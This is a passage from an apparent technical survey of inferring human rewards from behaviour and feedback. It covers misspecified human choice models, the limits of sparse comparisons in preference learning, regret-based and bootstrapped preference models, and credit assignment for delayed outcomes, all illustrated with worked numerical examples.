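For example, suppose a woman goes to a mediocre café two streets away when a good restaurant is six streets away, but goes to the restaurant when both are two streets away. A program might consider only two planners, one that looks two streets ahead and one that looks all the way, and only rewards that depend on the food. It can then infer from the second choice that she prefers the restaurant, and from the first that she doesn't look far ahead. But a far-sighted woman who dislikes walking would make the same choices, and the program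 can't infer this because none of its rewards includes walking.

Shah and others (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this required assuming either that the planner is close to noisy rationality or that the program can first learn the planner from examples. Both assumptions are normative, though much weaker than a complete list of biases. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group found serious practical difficulties with the approach.

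### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so this agreement must rest on shared assumptions. Armstrong's later essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* attributes these assumptions to an evolved "empathy machine". People predict others partly by using their own goals and sense of what is reasonable, which makes the sensible split of behaviour into goals and planning seem like a fact about the other person. An agent without this machinery would find it simpler to assume that everyone is fully rational. The essay claims that even a superintelligent AI that could predict human behaviour perfectly might conclude this without being wrong.

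A language model trained on human text has more evidence about what people want than an observer who only sees what they do. Someone who writes that she meant to exercise but watched television again has labelled her own action as a mistake. From enough remarks like this, a model can learn how people usually split behaviour into goals and mistakes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because writing is behaviour too, and a planner that makes people misdescribe themselves would fit the same text. Somebody still has to assume that such remarks are evidence of what the writer wants. But that assumption is modest, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few modest assumptions would let a program infer the rest from data.

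People's remarks about their own values are not a reliable standard, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and that people were partly blind to their own biases. A model that predicts these self-assessments perfectly will reproduce their errors.

It is also unclear how much of this knowledge current training methods use. The usual method fits a reward model to people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats mistakes as random noise and has no explicit place for what the language model has learned about systematic ones. The usefulness of the resulting assistants is good evidence that they can tell what people want from everyday requests, but much weaker evidence about cases where people approve of something that is bad for them by their own standards.

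Sometimes people don't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. At each step she suggests an option, the robot picks that one or another, and she finds out how good the robot's choice was. Suppose she once had a badly cooked fish and now asks for beans every evening. If the robot treats her requests as settled preferences, it will always serve beans, and she will never learn that she would prefer a well-cooked fish. A robot that takes into account that she is still learning would serve fish now and then, and gradually less often.

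Chan has since reviewed the work in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, after language models had become capable. He still thinks it is important to model how people fall short of rationality, but finds it far from obvious how to do this in working algorithms. The original paper avoided the difficulty by using a neural network to search for good robot strategies in simulation, and he regrets that it included no test on real human data.

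### Which errors a standard model tolerates

A choice model can also be roughly right. Skalse and Abate derive conditions for exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the model leads to faulty inferences. An error in the model is harmless if the inferred reward is still equivalent to the true one for the intended purpose.

Suppose the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment that the data came from. The Boltzmann model infers that the value of an action a in state s is

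Q(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + a number that depends only on s

The modeller therefore infers that the best action is the one the person takes most often. If her most frequent action in every state is also her best one, the modeller finds the right policy, however her mistakes are distributed. A wrong β is harmless here too, since it only rescales the values. The model fails when her most common action isn't her best one, as with the woman who likes lentils but leaves some on 80 percent of evenings. The research summary *Data for IRL* gives the example of a risk-averse person who prefers a safe option to a gamble with a higher expected value. A program that doesn't account for her caution will conclude that she values the safe option more than the gamble.

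Ng and Russell originally assumed that the behaviour is optimal, which rules out mistakes. If the woman orders beans on one evening in a hundred, this assumption implies that she values beans exactly as much as fish.

The maximum-entropy model is also less robust than the Boltzmann model to wrong assumptions about planning. Suppose a woman at a fork turns left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent. The left turn leads to ten equally good footpaths, which she uses equally often, and the right turn leads to one. Both models assume that she usually does what is good for her, but the maximum-entropy model compares whole routes. Each route on the left has a probability of 0.06 and the route on the right has a probability of 0.4, so under this model the right-hand route is better by log(0.4/0.06), about 1.9. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational and compares the best route on each side, the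 left is better by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4.

All these models also assume that the person and the modeller have the same information about the environment. *Data for IRL* describes a walker who takes a longer route because she doesn't know about a shortcut. A program that assumes she knows about it will infer that she enjoys something along the longer route.

### Options the person never had

We could equally say that the walker had fewer options than the program assumed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

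As with the lentils, repetition makes the mistake worse. If the robot assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds on which packet is worth 2 more to her than the other, five such purchases move the odds to about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the flashy one, although she had only one option each time.

The error is easy to detect if the person does something the robot considered impossible, and the robot can then fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which her choice was on the robot's list. On four grid maps, a simulated person picked the best path from her own list, and a robot interpreted the choice using a different list. When the robot's list contained everything on hers and more, it tended to end up less confident than it should have been. When its list was missing some of her options but both contained the best path, it tended to be overconfident.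 (The peanuts show that a list that is too long can also make a robot overconfident.)

The median regret, measured against what the robot would have done with the right list, was zero in each class of error, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. Regret was largest when the person's and the robot's lists each contained paths missing from the other, and only the robot's included the best path. The person then chooses the best of a poor selection, while the robot thinks she rejected several better paths. In the extreme case, it thinks she chose the worst path available, and its beliefs move towards the opposite of her true reward.

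A plausible human habit can also cause large errors. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to treat a goal as the place to stop. The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among others. The best path on this map avoided the lava and didn't end at the goal, so the person never considered it and instead demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot learned a very inaccurate reward, with a regret of 0.67 on a scale where the goal was worth 2.

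Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors do no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is equally likely to be hers or the robot's, then swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. This does not help a modeller whose errors all go the same way, for instance because it is easier to list what is on the shelves than to know what a shopper noticed.

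### How much damage a small error does

Even a very accurate model of human behaviour can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows this for people choosing from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, in every state and under every reward, but whose inferred reward is still badly wrong. The recorded actions are even the ones this person was most likely to take.

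The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. For example, she might be unusually likely to turn the wheel to 12.43 degrees, but behave normally at 12.42 and 12.44. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and look for a condition that excludes her. They require the logarithm of the probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, both for the real person and for the model. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make her switch to vanilla. The expected error then satisfies

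E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(person ‖ model) ]

Here θ* is the true reward parameters, θ̃ is the inferred ones, and c is the strength of the concavity. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's predictions under the true reward are from what the person does, averaged over the states she visits. When the condition holds, halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error in the inferred parameters.

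The constant c matters a lot. Suppose the model predicts that a woman will choose fish over beans 99 percent of the time, given her true reward, but she actually does so 99.9 percent of the time. The divergence is only about 0.007, but with β = 1, the true difference in value is 4.6 and the inferred difference is 6.9, a squared error of 5.3. If the model had predicted 50 percent and she had chosen fish 50.9 percent of the time, the inferred difference would have been off by only 0.04. Errors in the model therefore distort the inferred strength of preference most for people who almost always make the same choice.

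Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the human model did not lead to large reward errors in their experiments. They tested simulated biases and real people's demonstrations in grid worlds and a moon-landing game. However, they assume that the data identify the reward, and they measure error in the reward's parameters rather than in the agent's resulting behaviour. They acknowledge that some environments amplify small reward errors, so one cannot bound performance without knowing where the agent will be used. They also give a simple navigation problem in which their condition fails.

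### Irrational people can reveal more

A bias that the modeller knows about can even make values easier to infer. Suppose a woman values a cake at either 4 or 8, and the walk to the bakery at −1. If she is rational, she goes in both cases, so her walk doesn't show which value is right. If she is short-sighted and counts the cake at a fifth of its value, she goes only if it is worth 8. An assistant that models her short-sightedness correctly can therefore infer the value from her choice. If she stays at home, an assistant that models her as rational will conclude that the cake is worth less than 1 to her, and won't bring her any.

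*Human irrationality* (2021) tested how such effects balance out and found that irrational behaviour sometimes hinders the inference and sometimes helps it, provided the robot knows the type of irrationality. When the robot instead always assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the harm was much greater than any difference between types of irrationality. This held in randomly generated environments and in a driving simulation. In one example, a person who could see only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward. The robot concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much worse than a more distant one, which the person had never considered.

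### Designers who err in one direction

Inverse reward design has the same weaknesses. In the first grass example, the designer could write a grass weight of −2 or 0. Suppose her true weight is −2, but while designing she counts damage to the grass at an eighth of its true importance. The direct path then looks slightly better to her than the detour (−2.5 against −3), and she writes 0 with probability 0.62.

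The standard model gives that mistake a probability of only 0.05. If she writes 0, the robot puts the probability that she doesn't mind grass at 0.94, and each further map on which she makes the same mistake multiplies the odds by about 15. A robot that allowed for her habit would put the probability at 0.54. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that written rewards are usually too generous, so this mistake may be common.

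She may also have written 0 because it never occurred to her that she could include grass. Then 0 was her only option, and the robot should have kept its even odds. Freedman and colleagues list written rewards among the kinds of feedback for which the robot has to guess what options the person had. The robot can't tell from the 0 alone whether she underestimated the grass, forgot it or doesn't mind it, so it would do better to show her the route across the lawn and ask.

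A robot could also do without a detailed model of her mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach with several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit εₖ on how far her behaviour falls short of the best. The method keeps every reward r for which

best possible return under r − return of demonstrator k under r ≤ εₖ

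holds for all the demonstrators.

Suppose one driver always takes road A, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best road, and another always takes road B, which is at most 0.3 worse. The method keeps the rewards under which no road is more than 0.1 better than A or more than 0.3 better than B. Adding demonstrators may shrink this set but never enlarges it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if she spends enough time on actions that nobody else has tried and the stated limit on her loss is small enough.

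They also prove that the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have given, even if nobody in the data is nearly perfect. The demonstrators must cover enough different behaviour, and some of their limits must be nearly exact. Maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep a fixed error on data where this method's guaranteed error is arbitrarily small. One reason is that fitting a choice model tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it isn't good for them. Experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model agreed with the theory.

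The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are correct. If the driver on road A actually loses 0.2, the method rules out the true reward, and no further demonstration can restore it. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the demonstrations alone can't show how far the drivers fall short. Looser limits are safer but leave more candidate rewards, and the method, like Ng and Russell's, needs a further rule for choosing among them.

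The same idea could be applied to a designer. If the robot assumes only that the behaviour she accepted is within ε of the best, and she accepted the detour around the lawn, the possible grass weights are those that satisfy

w ≤ (ε − 1) / 2

With ε = 0, the robot can conclude that she dislikes grass by at least 0.5 per cell, but with ε = 1, it must allow that she may not mind grass at all.

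## Sparse feedback: few comparisons and one score per episode

Even with the right choice model, an agent learns at most one bit of information from a yes-or-no answer, so each answer at best halves the number of candidate rewards. Twenty perfect answers can separate about a million candidates (2²⁰).

People's answers are less reliable than that. If an answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

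1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.75 this is about 0.19 bits, and separating a million candidates takes at least 106 answers. A woman who comments on one dinner a fortnight would need four years to give them.

These figures also hold only if each question splits the candidates evenly. If the assistant is already 90 percent sure what she will say, even a perfectly reliable answer carries only 0.47 bits on average. Mindermann's agent picks its questions using a formula that accounts for this, but computing the formula exactly is practical only when the candidates are few or simple.

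### Seven hundred comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that sparse comparisons can be enough to train an agent. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent practising a task and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a neural network reward function to these choices, and the agent trained on that reward while more choices came in.

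For simulated robots, the group used 700 answers from a person. Across the robot tasks and a set of Atari games, the experiments took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1 percent of what the agent did, but it was enough to learn most of the tasks. With about an hour of feedback, the group also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

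Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, as a compromise between single frames and whole trajectories. People could compare clips nearly as fast as single frames, and their answers were much more useful. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had asked about whole trajectories, with less than ten times as many hours of human work.

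The model in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that a person comparing two clips answers at random 10 percent of the time, and so is wrong at least 5 percent of the time. Each answer then carries at most 0.71 bits, and 700 answers carry at most 500 bits, about as much as 60 characters of plain text. This is far too little to set every parameter in a neural network, so much of the learned reward must have come from assumptions built into the network and its training, such as that similar situations have similar rewards.

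To choose the clips, the group trained several copies of the reward network on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs for which the copies' predictions differed most. This avoids pairs for which every copy predicts that either clip is about equally likely to be preferred. But the copies can also differ in ways that don't affect what the agent should do. If some set the penalty for a crash at 10 and others at 100, a question about crashes would be informative about the reward, although the agent should avoid crashing in either case. The group called the method a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

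The approach has since moved from video games to language models, where a person usually compares two whole answers to the same prompt. Developers now normally build the reward network from a model already trained on large amounts of text, rather than training it from scratch. Some newer methods drop the separate reward network and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, and often another model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Most of these changes left the Bradley–Terry formula in place.

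### One label for a whole episode

Sometimes the only feedback is one score at the end. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that this score is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps, plus noise. The agent knows what it did, so it can count how often it took each action in each state and look for the rewards that best explain the scores:

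r̂ = argmin over r of [ Σ (d·r − score)² + λ·‖r‖² ]

Here d is the list of counts for an episode, the sum runs over all past episodes, and the last term keeps the estimates small when there is little data. This is linear regression, with the score as the outcome and the counts as the explanatory variables. If the meal assistant chooses from 30 dishes and receives one score per week, it needs at least 30 weeks of sufficiently different menus to work out what each dish is worth, and more if the scores are noisy.

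The assistant may never learn how much she values each dish if the menus don't vary in the right way. Suppose pasta is worth 3 to her and curry is worth 1, and the assistant always serves them in the same week, once each. Together they add 4 to every score. Values of 2 and 2, or 10 and −6, would fit the scores equally well, so the assistant can learn only the sum. After a year with λ = 1, the regression gives just under 2 for each dish, because that is the smallest pair of numbers that nearly fits. If she is then home for only one of the two dinners, the assistant has no reason to choose the pasta. It could learn the separate values by serving pasta without curry for a few weeks, which an observer of someone else's behaviour could not do.

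The algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analyse explore in this way. One adds a bonus to plans whose value is still uncertain. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a random reward function from those still plausible and acts on it, so it tries each dish with roughly the probability that the dish is best. For both, the total regret grows in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode halves each time K quadruples.

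With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the paper's best bound on the agent's total loss over K episodes is roughly S·A·H·√K. The agent can't lose more than H·K in any case, so the bound guarantees nothing until K exceeds (S·A)². With only 10 states and 5 actions, that is 2,500 episodes, or 48 years of weekly scores. This estimate ignores constants and logarithms, and an agent may do much better than its bound. This version of the method also assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the state, and it requires a computation that is infeasible for large problems. The Thompson-sampling versions are practical to compute but have weaker bounds.

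A sum is also a poor description of some judgements. Two fish dinners may each be good, but she may dislike having them on consecutive days. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a weaker kind of feedback with a more flexible model behind it. The agent gets one label, good or bad, for the whole episode. It is easy to check whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes, for example, and hard to score each movement of its arm. The probability of a good label is

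P(good | ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(ξ)))

where φ(ξ) lists features of the whole trajectory and w is unknown. "Fish on consecutive days" can be one of these features, as long as somebody has thought of it.

The agent in this setting tries to earn as many good labels as possible, which can lead to odd behaviour. If the total w·φ is −3 before Sunday's dinner, she has a 5 percent chance of calling the week good. A familiar dinner would leave the total unchanged, while an adventurous one would raise or lower it by 4 with equal probability, increasing the chance of a good label to 37 percent. If the total were +3, the same adventurous dinner would reduce the chance from 95 to 63 percent. The agent should therefore take risks in bad weeks and avoid them in good ones, even if she only wants each dinner to be as good as possible on average.

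Chatterji and colleagues prove that the regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. They assume that the logistic formula is correct and that the agent is given the features and a limit B on the size of w. The bound worsens as B grows, by a factor of up to e^(B/2), because the labels carry little information when nearly every week is certain to get the same one.

Their first algorithm may also be infeasible to compute. A second one is efficient if the features are sums over steps and the environment is "explorable", though its regret grows somewhat faster. An environment is explorable if, for every direction in the space of features, some policy produces a noticeable amount of it. An environment in which pasta and curry always came together would not be explorable, because no policy could produce more of one than of the other.

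### What a comparison expresses

The Bradley–Terry formula for clips assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and ignore what happens next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, even though only that one contains damage.

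They propose that people judge how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

regret(σ) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here σ is a clip, V*(s) is the return from acting optimally from state s onward, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. This is the clip's regret as the person sees it, not the regret of an agent that acts on a wrong reward. The probability of choosing a clip now depends on the difference in regret between the two clips, instead of the difference in summed reward.

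If the crash has a reward of −50 and the scrape −5, the summed rewards are 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second. The standard model therefore predicts that people will choose the second clip only 0.7 percent of the time. The regret model predicts that they will almost always choose it. The first clip has a regret of 50 because the driver turned a safe situation into a certain crash, while the second has a regret of 0 because the driver did as well as possible in a bad situation.

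The paper proves that comparisons based on summed reward can fail to reveal the best policy in three cases, even with unlimited comparisons and an exactly correct model.

- *The answers contain no mistakes.* They then give only a ranking, which can't settle how to gamble, as with the omelette and the soufflé.
- *Episodes can end at different times.* Adding the same number to the reward for every step changes two clips of equal length by the same amount, so no comparison reveals it. An agent that loses 1 per step will hurry to its goal. If the learned reward is 2 higher throughout, the agent gains 1 per step and does best never to arrive.
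- *Each clip is a single step.* The discount factor then has no effect on the answers, so the agent can't learn how much the person cares about the future.

The second case is compatible with the result of Skalse's group that unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward, because that result requires comparisons between fragments of different lengths, where the added number no longer cancels. Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. In grid worlds with episodes of variable length, Knox and colleagues found that the standard model did catastrophically badly without a correction like this.

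They also prove that comparisons based on regret always reveal the set of best policies, with or without noise. The clips with zero regret are exactly those in which every action is optimal, and people rank them above all others. The guarantee covers only the environment people were judging, because comparisons based on regret can't rule out potential shaping.

Knox's group tested which model describes people better by teaching online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gained 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a dollar or two per move depending on the road surface. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the group had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual answer. The average error was 0.57 for the regret model and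 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

The regret model is clearly better than the summed-reward model at predicting individual answers, but neither does it well. By the measure used earlier, the regret model provides just under 0.2 bits per answer and the summed-reward model about 0.1, even though both were given the true reward. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, learning with the regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often, but with several hundred, both models reached that level.

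### When people are wrong about what comes next

The workers had learned the rules of the game before they made any comparisons, but outside a laboratory, someone may judge a clip by consequences that won't occur. In *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A woman wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. She therefore prefers the clip in which it moves left. Under the regret model, an agent that knows the true layout and assumes she does too can explain her choice only by inferring that something valuable lies on the left.

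Their alternative scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward within the clip plus whatever the person expects to follow:

score(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_end)

V is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong, and the agent learns it together with r. The woman's mistake about the grid ends up in V, which the agent can discard, and r contains only her wish for treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function can represent her preferences and if she judges every clip using one consistent expectation of what happens next. They analyze what an agent would learn from unlimited data and find the following.

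| How the person chooses | Agent assumes summed reward | Agent assumes regret | Agent assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By summed reward | learns her goals | may fail | learns her goals |
| By regret | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | may fail | may fail | learns her goals |

The bootstrapped model is the safest assumption in this table, partly because it includes the summed-reward model as the special case where V is zero everywhere. However, it has more unknowns. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, an agent learning 25 rewards and 25 expectations needed about 15,000 comparisons of short trajectories to estimate the rewards to within about a tenth of their range. One person working at the speed of Christiano's contractors would take 12 to 21 hours to make those comparisons. Comparing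 only trajectories that end in the same state is quicker, because V then cancels.

If both trajectories in every pair start in the same state, the agent can add any potential to r and subtract it from V without changing its predictions. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same state, so comparisons between them can't, on their own, separate what people value from what they expect.

### Filling the gap with prior knowledge

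Twenty answers that are right 75 percent of the time together carry fewer than four bits of information, enough to distinguish about 14 candidates. Any further detail has to come from the agent's prior, which a language model can supply.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system on this idea and tested it with 30 people. In the first study, 21 participants watched an agent gather apples on a grid where other agents had their own orchards, and each taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The system grouped the recorded trajectories by similarity and showed a typical one from each group. The participant explained whether it was respectful and why. The system then used GPT-3.5 to guess which features the participant was relying on, suggest others, and ask whether they mattered. Its final question was about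 the trajectory that was hardest for it to classify. The same language model served as the reward function, using the whole conversation to classify new trajectories as respectful or not.

The baseline used the same language model and the same kind of explained examples, but without the conversation about features. The second study, with nine participants, was about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In both studies, the researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels from each person.

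| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Explained examples per person | 4 | 6 |
| Language model with dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network, 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Small network, labels from everyone pooled | 48% | 77% |

The figures are the share of scenarios in which each method's label matched the participant's, adjusted in the first study for one label being more common. Pooling everyone's labels failed in the first study because people meant different things by respect. They used 12 features between them, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Participants in the second study agreed more, and pooling did little harm.

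The small network probably did so well in the second study because its input was a list of 26 numbers describing each accident. Someone had already decided what was relevant, which is also a kind of prior knowledge. Where such a list exists, a few dozen labels may be more useful than a conversation.

The dialogue also took longer than a comparison by label count suggests. In the second study, the conversation took 18 minutes on average, while participants labelled 50 scenarios in 12. At that rate, 30 labels would have taken about 7 minutes and produced the better model. In the first study, the conversation took 16 minutes and 30 labels took about 8, but the conversation gave the better result. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so a current model might well do better with the same conversation.

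Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the language model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since people often work out what they want only when they face a concrete case. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so if the conversation had moved their views towards features that the language model could easily recognise, part of the 9-point gain would come from changing what they wanted.

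A prior learned from many people's writing is also least helpful to someone who differs from them. If the model starts with odds of 19 to 1 that she dislikes a dish, and each of her answers is right 75 percent of the time, she has to say she likes it three times in a row before the model's odds favor her liking it. At starting odds of 1,000 to 1, she has to say so seven times, and she may not comment on that dish seven times in a year.

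### Low error and high regret

Blair's group measured how often a reward model agreed with people on a fixed collection of scenarios. But an agent that optimises the learned reward won't stay within such a collection. Suppose a diner values every dish at 5 except one, which she values at −10. The reward model is exactly right about the other dishes but puts that one at +10. If that dish made up one in a thousand of the dinners in the data, the model's average error over the data is only 0.02. Yet an assistant that trusts the model will serve her that dish every night, at a loss of 15 each time compared with any other dish.

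Fluri and others proved in 2024 that this is a general problem. For any average error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. For a fixed distribution that covers everything the agent could do, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. In the example, an average error below 0.02 would rule out this mistake. But if the dish appeared once in a million dinners, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller, and a small number of answers won't get it that low.

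A common precaution is to penalise the agent for departing from the behaviour that produced the data. Fluri's group showed that similar problems persist, partly because of the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the old menus, the assistant serves each dish in proportion to its old frequency times exp(estimated value/λ). The bad dish makes up about 1 percent of dinners at λ = 2, 13 percent at λ = 1, and 96 percent at λ = 0.5. A penalty strong enough to be safe also prevents the assistant from improving the menus much.

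A better fix is to collect feedback on what the agent does after it starts optimising. Once the assistant has served the dish for a few nights, the dish is no longer rare in the data, and one or two complaints will correct the estimate. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training kept their agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. However, each change in behaviour may need new feedback, which is scarce, and the method assumes that it is acceptable for the agent to make the mistake before being corrected.

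More feedback of the same kind won't always help. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky action that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. If the true prize is 11, a learned prize of 9 still fits every possible error-free comparison, but it leads the agent to refuse a risk it should take.

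## Delayed feedback: late outcomes, early indicators and impatience

A weekly score is sparse, but it arrives before the assistant has to plan the next week. The result of a check-up after six months arrives only after several hundred meals, and the assistant then has to find out which of them made a difference. It also needs to know how much the woman cares about a benefit that is half a year away.

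### Which action earned the signal

Even a delay of half a second causes trouble if the agent acts quickly. In TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone published in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. She needs a moment to react, and by then the agent may have done something else. TAMER therefore divides each signal among the recent actions, in proportion to the probability that she was reacting to each one. It fits a function Ĥ, the approval that an action deserves in a given state, so that

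signal ≈ Σ cₜ · Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ)

where cₜ is the share of credit for step t. Suppose people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. If two actions of 0.3 seconds each fill that window, each gets half the credit, and the action in progress when she presses the button gets none.

This assumes that the designer knows how long people take to react. It also assumes that the person judges each action with its later effects already in mind, because TAMER's agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval and doesn't add up future signals. The person therefore has to work out those effects herself, which is reasonable in a simple game but not when the effects are on her cholesterol. If she pressed the button on hearing her test result, TAMER would attribute her feedback to whatever the agent had done in the previous second.

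RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, handles longer delays by learning to predict the final return. A neural network g reads the steps of an episode in order and forecasts how it will end. Each step then receives the change in the forecast as its reward:

r′ₜ = g(steps up to t) − g(steps up to t − 1)

Suppose a game ends with a treasure worth 100 that the agent can reach only by picking up a key near the start. So far it has picked up the key in a fifth of its episodes and reached the treasure in half of those. The forecast return is therefore 10 at the start and 50 once the agent has the key, so picking up the key earns an immediate reward of 40. If the forecasts are right, the changes in forecast over an episode add up to the final return minus the starting forecast. When every episode starts in the same state, the starting forecast is the same for all of them,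 so subtracting it doesn't change which behaviour is best. On Atari games, RUDDER helped most where the rewards came late.

The network needs many complete episodes to learn from, and one woman's check-ups supply two a year. It also learns which steps accompany a good result, whether or not they cause it. Suppose she runs and asks for salad on days when she feels well. If the network's data include her meals but not her runs, it will forecast a better result after each salad and attribute the benefit of running to the salad. An assistant that sometimes chose salads at random could separate the two effects.

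The 40 points for the key are also not evidence that anybody values keys. Like potential shaping, the method moves reward from one time to another. An agent that was still rewarded for collecting keys in a game where they opened nothing would waste time on them.

### Forecasting an outcome from its first days

Attribution can only begin once the outcome is known, but an agent often has to act long before that. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that listeners return to over two months, but it can't know whether a show released today is one of them until those two months have passed. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe a method that learns from the partial information available in the meantime, which they call *progressive feedback*.

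Each listener's history with a show is a list of 60 numbers, one per day, with a 1 if she listened that day and a 0 if she didn't. The reward is their sum. For a new show, the program starts with a normal prior over the average history, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It estimates both from older shows, so Σ shows, for instance, how closely listening on day 3 is related to listening on day 40. Individual listeners vary around the show's average with covariance V.

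An earlier version of the work, by McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, gives the update for a listener whose history z is known only up to day ℓ:

μ′ = μ + K · (z − μ)₁…ℓ

Σ′ = Σ − K · Σ₁…ℓ,all

K = Σall,₁…ℓ · (Σ₁…ℓ,₁…ℓ + V₁…ℓ,₁…ℓ)⁻¹

The subscripts pick out the days so far. The difference (z − μ)₁…ℓ is how far the listener's first ℓ days departed from the forecast, and K turns it into a correction for all 60 days, including those that haven't happened yet. The program does this for every listener and adds each new day's data as it arrives. This repeated use of Bayes' rule is called a *Bayesian filter*. A normal distribution describes a list of zeros and ones poorly, but McDonald and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the program estimates an average over many listeners.

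With one early indicator x and one late outcome y, the update reduces to two lines:

forecast of y = mean of y + ρ · (σy / σx) · (x − mean of x)

remaining variance of y = (1 − ρ²) · σy²

where ρ is the correlation between the two and the σs are their standard deviations. A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it leaves 1 − 0.64, or 36 percent, of the outcome's variance. In Spotify's data, listeners were active on about 3 of the 60 days on average. Suppose that the average differs between shows with a standard deviation of 1, and that a new show's first week is one standard deviation better than usual. The forecast is then 3.8 active days, with a standard deviation of 0.6. There is still a 9 percent chance that the show is worse than average.

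These figures assume the program has the show's exact first-week average. If the variance among listeners to the same show is ten times the variance among show averages, data from ten listeners leaves 68 percent of the variance in the outcome unexplained, and data from a thousand leaves 37 percent. More listeners can't bring it below 36 percent, because the remaining uncertainty is about what happens after the first week.

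### How much early feedback is worth

Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit of not waiting with the *value of progressive feedback*:

VoPF(t) = I(true average reward ; all feedback by day t | complete histories by day t)

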